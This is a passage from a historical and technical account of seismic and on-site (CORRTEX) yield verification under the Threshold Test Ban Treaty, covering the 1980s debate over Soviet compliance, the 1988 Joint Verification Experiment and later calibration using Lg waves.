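| Reading | Ten tests at 150 kilotons | Ten tests at 200 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 206 | 275 |
| 2nd | 185 | 246 |
| 3rd | 172 | 229 |
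| 4th | 162 | 216 |
| 5th | 154 | 205 |
| 6th | 146 | 195 |
| 7th | 139 | 185 |
| 8th | 131 | 175 |
| 9th | 122 | 163 |
| Lowest | 109 | 145 |

A state that never exceeds the limit will thus produce about five readings above it in ten tests, and the highest will be a little over 200 kilotons. That reading alone would suggest a test more than a third over the limit. In about 22 percent of such ten-test series, at least one reading will be above 225 kilotons.

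Now suppose that an analyst has a single reading of 180 and wants to know whether the test was a legal 150 or an illegal 200. The reading is 0.51 standard deviations below what a 200-kiloton test should give and 0.88 above what a 150-kiloton test should give. The ratio of the two heights of the bell curve is

exp[(0.88² − 0.51²)/2] ≈ 1.3

so the reading favours 200 over 150 by only 1.3 to 1. An analyst who began with no preference between the two would now put the chance of a violation at 56 percent. One who began by thinking that violations were rare, say one test in five, would put it at about 24 percent. Better instruments would help surprisingly little: with a factor of uncertainty of 1.3, a reading of 180 still favours 200 by only 1.9 to 1, and with a factor of two the ratio is 1.1 to 1.

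The Office of Technology Assessment was less cautious about single readings when it compared the treaty's limit to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police ignore a radar reading of 58.7, equivalent to 160 kilotons, but give a ticket above 65. By that standard, the Office suggested, a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would be enough to conclude that a violation was likely. The comparison is unfortunate because seismic yield estimates are much less precise than police radar. If the uncertainty is a factor of 1.5, a test at exactly 150 kilotons will give a reading of 180 or more nearly one time in five. The series of legal tests in the table includes two such readings.

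Several tests together are far more informative than one. If the errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of ten readings reduces the factor of uncertainty from 1.5 to 1.14. The average for ten tests at 150 kilotons should then fall between 132 and 171, and for ten tests at 200 between 176 and 227, so the two ranges do not overlap. A single reading of 200 favours a true yield of 200 over one of 150 by 2.6 to 1, while ten readings that average 200 favour it by about 16,000 to 1. Random error therefore could not conceal regular testing at 200 kilotons for long. An occasional violation among many legal tests is harder to find, because it hardly changes the average.

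However, averaging does not reduce an error that all the readings share. On Evernden and Marsh's curve, a bias correction that is too small by 0.10 multiplies every reading by 1.33, so ten tests at 150 kilotons would give exactly the readings in the right-hand column. Unless there is outside evidence about the correction, the odds between ten tests at 200 kilotons and ten at 150 with a correction 0.10 too small should be 1 to 1, however many tests one adds. An analyst who forgot about the shared error would calculate odds of 16,000 to 1 in favor of a violation even though every test was at 150 kilotons. An error of 0.10 is plausible because the rival estimates of the bias at Semipalatinsk, 0.35 and 0.45, differ by that much.

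### How large the random error really was

The American government had considerable evidence on random error from its own tests. Sandia National Laboratories, another US weapons laboratory, had been estimating the yields of Nevada explosions for more than 25 years from a network of seismometers around the test site. In *Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS*, Garbin (1989) used the network's records to find out how well it would estimate yields if the analysts knew as little about the site as they would about a foreign one. He treated the site as a single geological region, although its rocks vary greatly, and fitted the calibration curves to explosions from all over it.

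For 66 tests between 80 and 250 kilotons, the readings scattered around the official yields by a factor of 1.21 at one standard deviation, or 1.45 at the 95 percent level (1.21 raised to the power 1.96). Below 20 kilotons the scatter was much larger, a factor of 1.66 at one standard deviation and 2.7 at 95 percent. Large explosions scatter less because they are set off deeper, nearly always below the water table, where wet rock transmits their energy more consistently.

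Garbin used stations within about 400 kilometres of the explosions, far closer than the American stations were to Shagan River before 1986. He fitted his curves to tests of known yield, so he was measuring the consistency of the estimates, not their absolute accuracy. Even so, his factor of 1.45 for large tests matches the Pentagon researchers' figure for Nevada P waves. So a factor of about 1.5 is a realistic estimate of the random error near the treaty limit, and much of the "factor of two" in the hearings was uncertainty about the bias.

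The dispute inside the government in 1987 was also about the value of the bias, according to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that the interagency committee split three to three over whether the Soviets had probably violated the treaty. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA thought a violation was not probable. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the secretary of defense thought it was. Reagan broke the tie in favour of a "likely" violation. Hafemeister had worked on one side of the argument and considers the process politicised, but the division he describes fits the statistics, because the seismic records that all six agencies had could not settle the value of the bias.

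### The Soviet and American records

The Office of Technology Assessment based its judgement on Soviet compliance on the whole pattern of tests. About ten of more than 200 Soviet explosions, and about as many American ones, could have central estimates above 150 kilotons. All the Soviet estimates lay within the range that should contain 90 percent of readings if no test had exceeded the limit.

Twenty tests at 150 kilotons would produce about ten readings above the limit, and twenty is a modest number for a programme of 200 tests. The American tests serve as a control because the United States knew its own yields and maintained that it was keeping to the limit. If the method put about ten American tests over 150 kilotons, ten Soviet readings over the limit were not in themselves evidence of cheating.

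But the comparison can only show how much of the excess could be due to random error. The curve came largely from Nevada, so American tests needed no bias correction and could not be used to check the correction for Kazakhstan. The count is also rather loose because it starts in 1974, when the treaty was signed, although both countries could legally test above 150 kilotons until the end of March 1976. The Office did not say how many of the ten came from that period.

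Lynn Sykes, whose yield estimates the Office used to support its finding, sat on the study's advisory panel. So did a former director of central intelligence, a former head of the CIA's arms control intelligence staff and a verification specialist from Livermore. The Office took sole responsibility for the conclusions. Livermore's statistical studies had reached the same result, which made the Office's case stronger than it would have been with Sykes's work alone.

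The Office also argued from Soviet behaviour. In 1987 the Soviets had proposed that American scientists measure explosions at the Soviet test site, both seismically and with CORRTEX. Using these measurements to calibrate the magnitude-yield curve would sharpen estimates of past tests as well as future ones, because the same curve applies to both. If the Soviets had been cheating for a decade, they would have been offering the Americans a way to prove it. This seems a good argument against large violations, but it is weaker against small ones, which even a calibrated curve might not expose.

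The same distinction remained when the government had better data. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation. The committee found the pattern of tests consistent either with compliance or with "a few slight violations", for which it saw no clear military reason. The example of the single reading explains why the committee could not choose between the two.

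### From a factor of two to a factor of 1.3

The American government had not always regarded a factor of two as a problem. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Nixon and Ford administrations judged the seismic methods of the time adequate because a sustained programme of tests above the limit would become visible, and because the Soviets would gain less from any single undetected violation than they lost under the limit.

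Those methods were in fact less accurate than the ones that Barker described in 1987, because the earlier factor of two was for 90 percent confidence, which on a bell curve means 1.645 standard deviations instead of 1.96. At 95 percent it becomes

2^(1.96/1.645) = 2^1.19 ≈ 2.3

Rounding 1.96 standard deviations up to two still does not produce the Office of Technology Assessment's figure of about 2.5. For a 150-kiloton test, the 95 percent range was about 66 to 343 kilotons under the standard that Nixon and Ford accepted, and 75 to 300 under the one that the Reagan administration rejected.

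The change of confidence level seems to have been innocent, since two standard deviations is a convenient number. But the choice of level can easily make one system look better or worse than another. The Office pointed out that, for a reading of 150 kilotons, a factor-of-1.3 system at 95 percent confidence, a factor-of-1.5 system at 80 percent and a factor-of-two system at 50 percent all give nearly the same range, about 115 to 195 kilotons. For a treaty limit, only errors on one side matter. In half of the 5 percent of cases outside the usual range, the true yield is below the range, which is no violation. A 95 percent range therefore gives 97.5 percent confidence that the yield is not above it.

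By the time of the study, the acceptable level of uncertainty had become a factor of 1.3, which was also the accuracy the administration claimed for CORRTEX. The Office reported that many people thought the government had chosen the standard for that reason. It objected to setting a standard this way, arguing that a monitoring method's accuracy can properly affect whether a treaty is worth having, but that the standard should come from the harm a violation could do. That harm also depends on the threshold, since a factor of two means a range of 150 kilotons for a limit of 100 but only 1.5 kilotons for a limit of one.

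Whether the stricter standard had any practical merit depends on the violation one has in mind. Suppose that the United States would accuse the Soviets whenever a reading was above the 95 percent range for a legal test at the limit. The chance that a single 300-kiloton test escapes is then as follows:

| Factor of uncertainty | Reading that triggers an accusation | Chance that a 300-kiloton test escapes |
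|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 300 kilotons | 1 in 2 |
| 1.5 | above 225 kilotons | 1 in 12 |
| 1.3 | above 195 kilotons | about 1 in 1,500 |

If a single test at twice the limit would have been a serious danger, the Defense Department had a reason to want an uncertainty factor of 1.3. It cited smaller Soviet warheads to argue that the danger had grown since 1974. But van der Vink and Paine note that high-yield testing had become less important because missiles were more accurate and smaller tests could better predict a weapon's full yield. Reducing the factor from two to 1.5 would already have removed most of the risk, and the Office thought that seismologists could do this from outside the Soviet Union with waves they were already recording.

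### The administration's objections to the study

A subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs examined the study on 28 June 1988, at the hearing where William Burns defended the finding of "likely" violation. The committee's record of the hearing, *Nuclear Testing* (1988), lists its three subjects as the study's conclusions, American testing policy, and the state of the talks in Geneva.

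Witnesses for the administration called the study "flawed" and said no one should use its conclusions to challenge the course of the negotiations. According to van der Vink and Paine, they offered no technical arguments. The committee asked them to submit some for the record, but the administration again produced none. The committee's chairman then added what van der Vink and Paine describe as an unprecedented foreword to the published transcript. In it he wrote of "unsupportable and unsubstantiated charges" and hoped the episode was an anomaly, because as a precedent it could harm arms control and national security policy.

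Van der Vink had directed the study, so he was not a neutral source on how it was received. But the chairman's rebuke is in the printed record, and a technical rebuttal would have been easy to cite if the administration had written one.

Barker had told the Senate the year before that seismologists had "no hard data" for estimating Soviet yields, only extrapolations from tests in other places. This was largely true, and it counts against the Office's more optimistic claims. Its factor of 1.5 for an uncalibrated Shagan River was the judgement of most seismologists, and nobody could check it against Soviet explosions of known yield. But the same lack of data weakened the charge of likely violation, which depended on accurate absolute yields. The Office's statistical argument was less affected, because the chance that a random error will hide a violation does not depend on the geology of the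 test site.

In June 1988 the administration again complained to the House committee of "inadequate data" to support the accuracy seismologists claimed. It also said that setting up seismic stations on Soviet territory and comparing their data with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose".

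## On-site measurement and the Joint Verification Experiment, 1986 to 1988

The Reagan administration had been pressing since 1983 to measure Soviet tests at the test site itself. Its preferred method was CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), which American scientists had developed in the mid-1970s. CORRTEX derives yield from the speed of the shock wave in the first few thousandths of a second, while the surrounding rock still flows like a liquid, so physicists call it a hydrodynamic method. The Soviet Union had already accepted the principle in the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb 1988) noted that the treaty allowed such measurements for groups of explosions with a planned total above 150 kilotons. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, had also supplied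 the analysis of CORRTEX for the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so his paper and that study are not independent sources on how the method works.

### From a crushed cable to a yield

Before an underground test, engineers lower the device and its instruments down a vertical shaft, the emplacement hole, and fill the shaft with sand, gravel and plugs. CORRTEX needs an electrical cable that passes close to the device and runs from a recorder on the surface to below the device's depth. The cable can go in the emplacement hole or in a satellite hole, a second shaft parallel to the first and about 10 metres away for yields near 150 kilotons.

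1. The recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return, which gives the cable's length.
2. The explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse, and its arrival at the recorder starts the clock.
3. The shock wave reaches the cable and crushes it, causing a short circuit. The pulses now return from that point, so the cable appears shorter.
4. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable at shallower and shallower depths, and the recorder logs the remaining length at preset intervals.

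If the crushing point is at height h above the device and the cable is a horizontal distance d away, the radius of the shock wave at that moment is

R = √(h² + d²)

This gives a series of radii and times. To turn them into a yield, analysts fit a curve known as the Los Alamos formula:

R = 6.29 Y^(1/3) (t / Y^(1/3))^0.475

with R in metres, t in milliseconds and the yield Y in kilotons. One millisecond after a 150-kiloton explosion, the formula puts the shock front 15.1 metres from the device. After a 300-kiloton explosion it is at 17.1 metres. Doubling the yield thus moves the front by only about two metres.

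The formula is an empirical fit, and it works for only part of the shock wave's expansion. For a 150-kiloton explosion, analysts use readings from about 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds, when the front is 11 to 24 metres away. In that interval, explosions of equal yield produce nearly the same radius in all the rocks the Americans had experience with. A simplified model that Lamb described shows how this can happen. In it the speed of the front is

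D = A [1 + (Rₜ/R)^(3/2)]

where A is the speed the wave settles to in that rock and Rₜ is the radius at which the front has slowed to twice A. For 150 kilotons in granite, A is 2.8 kilometres a second and Rₜ is 20 metres. In wet tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, they are 1.45 kilometres a second and 37 metres. At 15 metres from the device, both sets of numbers give a speed of about 7.1 kilometres a second. At 40 metres the front would be moving at 3.8 in granite and 2.7 in tuff.

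In 1988 physicists did not fully understand why so many rocks behaved alike in this interval. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that other kinds of rock required tests or modelling to establish the interval. As an example of the formula failing, it cited a typical low-yield test in alluvium (loose sediment), for which the estimates averaged about 60 percent of the actual yield.

### The factor of 1.3 and the four trials

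In the Los Alamos formula, the estimated yield grows as the 5.7th power of the radius, so small errors in distance cause large errors in yield. Midway through the useful interval, 1.6 milliseconds after a 150-kiloton explosion, the front should be at 18.9 metres. An analyst who took it to be at 19.9 metres would calculate 201 kilotons. This agrees with the Office of Technology Assessment's rule that an error of one metre changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons near the treaty limit. The holes are hundreds of metres deep and drills drift off course, so surveyors have to trace the satellite hole with laser or gyroscopic equipment.

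The yield estimate also depends on the time interval analysts use. Piledriver, an American test in granite, had an announced yield of 62 kilotons. Its shock wave data came from SLIFER, an older cable system than CORRTEX, but the analysis is the same. Van der Vink and Paine report that readings from a 4.5-millisecond window give yields from about 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. A narrower window, chosen from earlier experience in granite, gives 45 to 75 kilotons, with an average of 60. The wide range somewhat overstates CORRTEX's uncertainty, because analysts fix the window by rule beforehand and nobody would have reported 175 kilotons as the yield. But the rule makes the window proportional to the cube root of the yield, and the yield is what analysts are trying to find at a foreign site. The rule also assumes that the rock is of a familiar kind.

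The device's container can also distort the reading. The cable records only the shallowest point at which something crushes it, so the calculation assumes that the shock wave is a sphere. The canister that holds the device and its instruments can be 15 metres long. If the device sits at one end, energy rushes to the other, and according to van der Vink and Paine this can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four within the standard layouts. The materials inside the canister can cause further errors of 20 to 30 percent. The Americans knew the layout of their own tests and could allow for it, but for Soviet tests they would need an agreement limiting the size of the canister and letting them watch the Soviets lower it and fill the hole.

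In August 1986 the Reagan administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet test sites, for explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock the United States had experience with. Officials often left out the condition about rock when they publicly compared CORRTEX with seismology. The prediction rested on four trials in Nevada with the cable in a satellite hole, too few to estimate the spread of errors precisely. The State Department claimed a factor of 1.15 for Nevada, but if the errors in the four trials had that spread, the true factor could plausibly have been anything from about 1.1 to 1.5. The United States also had about 100 CORRTEX measurements from emplacement holes and several dozen older SLIFER measurements from satellite holes. The forecast of 1.3 was therefore reasonable, but nobody had yet tried the method on a Soviet test.

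### On-site measurement or calibrated seismology

CORRTEX was attractive mainly because it needed no correction for mantle bias, the problem behind most of the dispute. Its cable lay only metres from the device, so the mantle did not affect the reading. The method would also measure each test separately, wherever on the site it took place. The reasoning for the change, given in the *Science* article *Test ban compliance*, was that seismometers outside the Soviet Union could not estimate yields accurately enough for effective verification. Garbin, who worked on seismic estimates at Sandia and had no obvious reason to favour the rival method, wrote that hydrodynamic measurement appeared to do better on individual American tests and did not need extensive calibration.

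Witnesses told Congress that CORRTEX, unlike seismology, was a "direct" measurement, and even that it eliminated bias. Lamb answered that both methods record how an explosion moves the rock and infer the yield from that motion. Both can therefore have systematic errors, and what matters is how large they are. In the alluvium test, for example, a systematic error made the hydrodynamic estimates 40 percent too low.

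Lamb and the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the Americans instead use CORRTEX to measure one or a few Soviet explosions on site, calibrate the seismic curve for Shagan River with the results, and rely on seismometers from then on. The Office expected calibrated seismology to match CORRTEX's factor of 1.3 near the treaty limit. Seismology would also cover tests below 50 kilotons, for which CORRTEX had no claimed accuracy, and tests already carried out. CORRTEX could not measure a secret test either, because the monitoring side had to know the location in advance.

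Regular on-site measurement also risked exposing secrets. Foreign personnel would be at the test site for perhaps ten weeks before each test. They would have to examine the outside of the canister, which might reveal the design of some experimental weapons. The cable also picks up the electromagnetic pulse that starts the timing, and a detailed record of that pulse would reveal how the device had performed. The American equipment was built so that it could not make such a record, and the U.S. government decided it could accept Soviet visitors in Nevada under the same rules.

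In 1988, the uncertainty factors of 1.3 for both methods were predictions. The seismic figure depended on a calibrated Shagan River behaving like Nevada, and the hydrodynamic figure depended on its rock behaving like rock the Americans knew. The methods were also less in competition than the debate implied, because a long canister disturbs the cable reading much more than the distant seismic signal, and the mantle disturbs only the seismic signal. If the errors are independent and each method has an uncertainty factor of 1.3, using both reduces it to 1.2.

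### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

American instruments reached the area around the test site through a private agreement, after a government plan had failed. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, the US government proposed putting an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then the Soviet Union had sent troops into Afghanistan and the United States had tightened controls on technology exports. The Americans decided that they could not supply the equipment.

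In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union observed a moratorium on nuclear tests until February 1987, so at first the stations had no nuclear explosions to record. The Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size instead. One of these, equivalent to 10 tons, produced a clear signal 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

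These experiments showed how well seismic waves travelled through the crust of eastern Kazakhstan. They could not calibrate the magnitude-yield curve near the treaty limit, because a 10-ton explosion is 15,000 times smaller than a 150-kiloton one. The stations also recorded P waves from distant earthquakes, which seismologists used to study the rock underneath. Priestley (1990), in *Propagation of Regional Phases in the Basin and Range*, reported that the crust at two sites in eastern Kazakhstan was 47 to 57 kilometres thick and resembled that under a station on the Canadian shield, one of the oldest and most stable parts of North America. This fits the geological explanation for the bias correction, although the attenuation that mattered most was in the mantle below.

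The US government was slower to act on the opportunity. An inter-agency report in July 1986 suggested seismic monitoring inside both countries as an area for cooperation. A year later, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union to continue the NRDC's work. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviets seemed fully willing, but the White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists lacked data from Soviet territory. IRIS, a consortium of American universities, then made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy, and a joint programme with the Geological Survey began in April 1988. *Analysis of IRIS data for Soviet nuclear explosions* (Hansen et al., 1989) used records of Semipalatinsk tests from four modern stations inside the Soviet Union.

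### The Soviet offer

When the two governments resumed talks on nuclear testing in the summer of 1986, the Soviets wanted to discuss a complete ban verified by seismometers, while the Americans wanted to use CORRTEX. According to Lamb, the Soviet Union broke the deadlock in April 1987 by suggesting experiments at both countries' test sites to compare the methods.

In the original Soviet version, each side would supply the nuclear device exploded at the other's site. Some types of device give nearly the same yield every time, so an American device at Shagan River could have had a yield that the Americans knew without relying on seismic or hydrodynamic measurement. But each country would have had to hand over a device without revealing how it worked, and in the end each side used its own device at its own site. With no independent yield for comparison, the two governments agreed to treat the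 hydrodynamic reading from the emplacement hole as the true yield for the experiment. They could therefore find out whether the seismic and hydrodynamic measurements agreed, but not whether the hydrodynamic measurement was right.

In September 1987 the American and Soviet governments announced full-scale negotiations, which opened in Geneva in November. At the Washington summit in December, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE). Twenty specialists from each country visited the other's test site in January 1988 to observe test preparations, and drilling began in March. The final agreement, signed at the Moscow summit on 31 May, ran to 105 single-spaced pages with its annex.

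On 28 June, the day William Burns defended before Congress the charge of "likely" violation, each side gave the other data on five of its earlier high-yield tests. The data included the yields, the local geology and recordings from five distant seismic stations. All the tests took place between 1978 and 1987, the period covered by the American accusation.

### Would a cheater have offered?

The Office of Technology Assessment argued that the Soviets would not have offered to allow calibration if they had been cheating. Calibration could have exposed past violations, because seismograms of earlier tests were in archives around the world, where the Soviets could not alter them.

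The strength of this argument depends on the size of the supposed violation. On Sykes's curve for Shagan River, a 300-kiloton explosion has a magnitude 0.24 higher than a 150-kiloton one. The magnitudes of equal-yield explosions in Nevada scatter by about 0.065, so after calibration a series of past tests at 300 kilotons would have stood out. A 165-kiloton test would differ from a 150-kiloton one by only 0.03, about half the normal scatter, so a state that had exceeded the limit by 10 percent would have risked very little by making the offer.

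The Soviet offer to allow on-site measurement was probably sincere, rather than a bluff that relied on an American refusal. The United States had declined to join the Soviet moratorium and the White House was cool towards seismic stations, but the Reagan administration had been asking for on-site measurement for four years and was likely to accept. The Soviets then allowed the measurement and also handed over the data on earlier tests.

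Gorbachev's offer is weaker evidence about his predecessors' conduct than about his own. The six largest tests on the list that Sykes and colleagues drew up took place between 1979 and 1984, before he came to power in March 1985, and a new leader who wanted a test ban might have accepted some embarrassment over earlier tests. Even so, the Soviet weapons establishment would have known the real yields and had good reason to warn him if any exceeded the limit.

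### Nevada, 17 August 1988

The agreement required both explosions to have yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each side could place cables in the emplacement hole and the satellite hole at both sites. It could also use recordings from its own national network and from five designated seismic stations in each country.

The American test, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August with several dozen Soviet scientists at the Nevada site. The Soviets recorded it with their own cables in both holes. According to Lamb, they could also use nearby seismic stations that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy had installed as the American half of their project. The Americans made hydrodynamic measurements too, and the two sides exchanged data in Geneva on 30 August.

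Press reports gave the expected yield as about 140 kilotons. On 8 September the *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX, the method the administration wanted to use to detect Soviet violations, had measured the American test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine presume that the two figures came from the two holes. Lamb, also relying on press reports, wrote that the US seismic network had put the explosion at about 140 kilotons, under the limit. TASS later gave the same figure for the Soviet network.

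The result was awkward for CORRTEX but did not discredit it. The two readings average 159 kilotons, and even with the narrow factor of 1.15 claimed for Nevada, the range runs from 138 to 183, which just includes 140. Lamb put the chance of one reading above 160 from a 140-kiloton explosion at about one in 40, and the chance of the actual pair of readings at about one in 300. The second figure is too low because it depends on the two cables being independent. They were only metres apart in the same rock, and an irregular shock wave or an unusual layer could have affected both. The device may also have yielded somewhat more than planned. An explosion of 150 kilotons would have been legal and would easily fit all four measurements.

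The Department of Energy reportedly decided to settle the matter by analysing the radioactive products of the explosion. Before any result was published, the State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the limit, and the American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below it. They may well have been right, since the United States knew the design of its own device. But under Burns's standard of proof "beyond reasonable doubt", and with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a test passes only if its measured yield is 115 kilotons or less. A Soviet test with the same two readings and no other evidence would have counted as another likely violation.

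### Shagan River, 14 September 1988

Four weeks later the Soviets set off their explosion at Shagan River, and American scientists measured it with CORRTEX cables in both holes. The US government chose not to record it with seismometers near the site, a decision Lamb attributed to the government's strong advocacy of hydrodynamic methods. A team of American and Soviet seismologists recorded it anyway. They reinstalled instruments at the three former NRDC sites, the nearest 160 kilometres from the explosion, and used a fourth station at Talgar, 740 kilometres to the south.

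A *New York Times* article on 30 October gave the on-site results as 115 kilotons by the American measurement and 122 by the Soviet one, figures that Sykes later quoted. The two teams used separate equipment and agreed to within about 6 percent, which is encouraging, but they measured the same shock wave, so any distortion in it would have affected both results.

Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) published the seismic estimate the following May in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*. They combined P waves and surface waves and got 113 kilotons. They had derived their calibration curves before the experiment, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the on-site readings. This was the first time anyone outside the two governments could compare a seismic yield from Shagan River with a measurement at the site, and the difference was about 5 percent. Surface waves alone were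 less precise and allowed a yield of up to 145 kilotons.

The recordings from inside the Soviet Union gave a more mixed result. Priestley and colleagues measured the Lg waves and found a magnitude just under 6.0. On a magnitude-yield curve that Howard Patton published in 1988, this corresponds to 118 kilotons, very close to the on-site readings, but on an earlier curve by Otto Nuttli it corresponds to 148. Both curves came from Nevada explosions, and only the on-site readings gave a reason to prefer Patton's. The Lg result therefore shows which curve suited Shagan River better, but is not really a separate confirmation of the yield.

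| Test | Measurement | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 17 August | American CORRTEX readings | about 155 and 163 |
| | US seismic network | about 140 |
| | Soviet seismic network | 140 |
| Shagan River, 14 September | American on-site measurement | 115 |
| | Soviet on-site measurement | 122 |
| | P waves and surface waves combined (Sykes and Ekstrom) | 113 |
| | Surface waves alone | up to 145 |
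| | Lg waves, Patton's curve (Priestley) | 118 |
| | Lg waves, Nuttli's curve (Priestley) | 148 |

Replacing the bias correction of 0.35 in Sykes's curve with the 0.2 that the government adopted in 1977 raises every yield estimate by 55 percent. The two on-site readings of the Shagan River test averaged 119 kilotons, which this change would have raised to about 184. The CIA's 20 percent reduction of 1986 would have lowered that estimate to about 147. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the method in use when Reagan first reported a likely violation to Congress would have put this legal test well over the limit.

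### What one calibration explosion can establish

Once an analyst knows the yield of one explosion at a site, they can calculate the yields of others there from the differences in magnitude, since the bias cancels. On Sykes's curve, an earlier test in the same part of Shagan River with a magnitude 0.10 higher than the JVE explosion's had 1.34 times the yield, or about 159 kilotons.

Errors in a single calibration explosion, though, carry over to every yield estimated from it. The on-site reading could be off by a factor of 1.3. The explosion may also have produced slightly stronger or weaker waves than is usual for its size, which in Nevada adds an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.33 even when seismologists combine several kinds of wave. The combined uncertainty is a factor of 1.47, or about 0.13 in magnitude. The JVE could therefore provide strong evidence against using no bias correction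 and some evidence against the 1977 value, but it was not precise enough to distinguish between corrections of 0.35 and 0.45.

By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for combined waves, the uncertainty in the bias before the experiment was a factor of roughly 1.4. Adding one calibration explosion to what seismologists already knew would reduce it to about 1.3. The total uncertainty for an individual past test would fall only from about 1.55 to 1.47. The five older Soviet yields could help more. If the Soviets had reported them honestly and they were accurate to 10 percent, averaging over them would cut the shared error to a factor of about 1.14. The JVE explosion provided a check on the reported yields, since a false one would not fit the difference in magnitude between that older test and the JVE explosion, which the Americans had measured.

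Sykes found that P waves from explosions in the north-eastern part of Shagan River were 0.145 magnitude units weaker than those from explosions of equal yield in the south-west. Applying a curve calibrated in the south-west to the north-east without correction would therefore underestimate yields there by a third. A single calibration point also gives little information about much smaller explosions and no direct information about Novaya Zemlya, for which Sykes recommended separate on-site measurements.

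### The official yields

The public learned the on-site figures for both explosions from newspapers. Sykes wrote in December 1991 that the official yields of the two JVE tests were still classified, as were those of the five earlier tests that each country had disclosed to the other. Outside seismologists had an independently measured yield for only one Shagan River explosion, while the US government had yields for that explosion and five more. It released none of these yields when it reaffirmed its charge against the Soviets in December 1988.

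The secrecy seems to have been mainly an American choice. In 1989 the *New York Times* reported that the United States opposed releasing the Soviet data. Van der Vink and Paine cite a sworn statement by Thomas Cochran of the NRDC. According to Cochran, Viktor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, said that the Soviets had proposed publishing the JVE data and the American delegation had refused. The former US ambassador to the talks said that the two sides had never agreed on a release, but did not say which side had objected.

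The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued the Department of Energy under the Freedom of Information Act. The department argued that Cochran's account of the Soviet position was hearsay, and that it could not disclose its own information about that position because it came from confidential diplomacy. The judge found in 1991 that if Moscow had already said it was willing to release the data, the United States had nothing left to negotiate. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up. In 1993, van der Vink and Paine still had to leave all six Soviet yields off their graph.

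## Checking the Soviet record against published yields, 1989 to 1992

The first Soviet yields that outside seismologists could use appeared in September 1989 in the journal *Atomnaya Energiya*. *Characteristics of 96 underground nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk proving ground* (Bocharov, Zelentsov and Mikhailov, 1989) described tests from 1961 to 1972 and gave yields for some of them. The three largest at Shagan River were 125 kilotons (30 November 1969), 165 kilotons (2 November 1972) and 140 kilotons (10 December 1972).

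All three explosions came before the treaty, so nobody had cited them as violations. They were useful for calibration because seismologists already had their magnitudes on record.

The published yields came from the accused party, and no foreigner had measured any of these explosions on site. Soviet officials could easily have hidden violations by dividing every old yield by 1.5, which would have made a 225-kiloton test in the 1980s look like a legal 150. Comparing the published yields with one another would not have exposed this, because their ratios would have been right. The JVE explosion was the only one at Shagan River that outsiders had measured on site, and it provided little basis for checking all the others.

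### Lg waves recorded in Norway

By then seismologists also had a much more precise way to compare Shagan River tests with each other. In 1983, Frode Ringdal of the Norwegian array NORSAR had suggested using an array to measure the strength of the whole Lg wave train instead of a single swing of the ground.

In *Comparative analysis of NORSAR and Grafenberg Lg magnitudes for Shagan River explosions*, Ringdal and Fyen (1988) applied the method to every available recording. They filtered signals from up to 42 seismometers to keep frequencies between 0.6 and 3 cycles per second. They then measured the root-mean-square amplitude (a kind of average strength) over two minutes, starting 12 minutes after the P wave arrived. Finally, they removed the background noise contribution and averaged the logarithms of the amplitudes over the array.

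Lg waves leave an explosion with nearly the same strength in every direction, so one distant array can provide much of the information that would otherwise require a worldwide network. They also stay in the continental crust, where irregularities in the mantle cannot focus or scatter them. For large explosions, the array average was repeatable to about 0.01 magnitude units. Ringdal and Fyen made the same measurement at Gräfenberg, an array in West Germany. For 35 well-recorded explosions, magnitudes from the two arrays agreed with a scatter of about 0.03 units, or less than 10 percent in yield. Sykes judged that a single Lg reading was often as precise as an average of P waves from 50 to 100 stations.

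This precision applied only to relative sizes, and Ringdal and Fyen warned readers not to take their small error figures as a measure of accuracy.

The method also failed at NORSAR for explosions below about 30 to 40 kilotons, whose Lg waves were too weak after more than 4,000 kilometres. Hansen et al. found that stations inside the Soviet Union could measure these smaller explosions. For one small explosion, the Lg signal was about 30 times the noise at stations 1,500 kilometres away, but barely above it at NORSAR. The relative sizes measured at one of those stations matched NORSAR's to about 0.03 units. Hansen, Ringdal and Richards (1990) extended the comparison to stations in China.

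### One test site with three different biases

Seismologists found that the difference between P-wave and Lg magnitudes varied across the Shagan River test site. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River Test Site*, divided the site along two geological faults. On average, P-wave magnitudes were 0.05 higher than Lg magnitudes in the south-west, 0.02 lower in the transition zone between the faults, and 0.10 lower in the north-east. Sykes drew similar boundaries and added 0.067 to P-wave magnitudes from the transition zone and 0.145 to those from the north-east to put them on the same scale as the south-west.

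In principle, either kind of wave could have been responsible for the difference. The two big tests of late 1972 help to decide, because the November one was in the south-west and the December one in the north-east:

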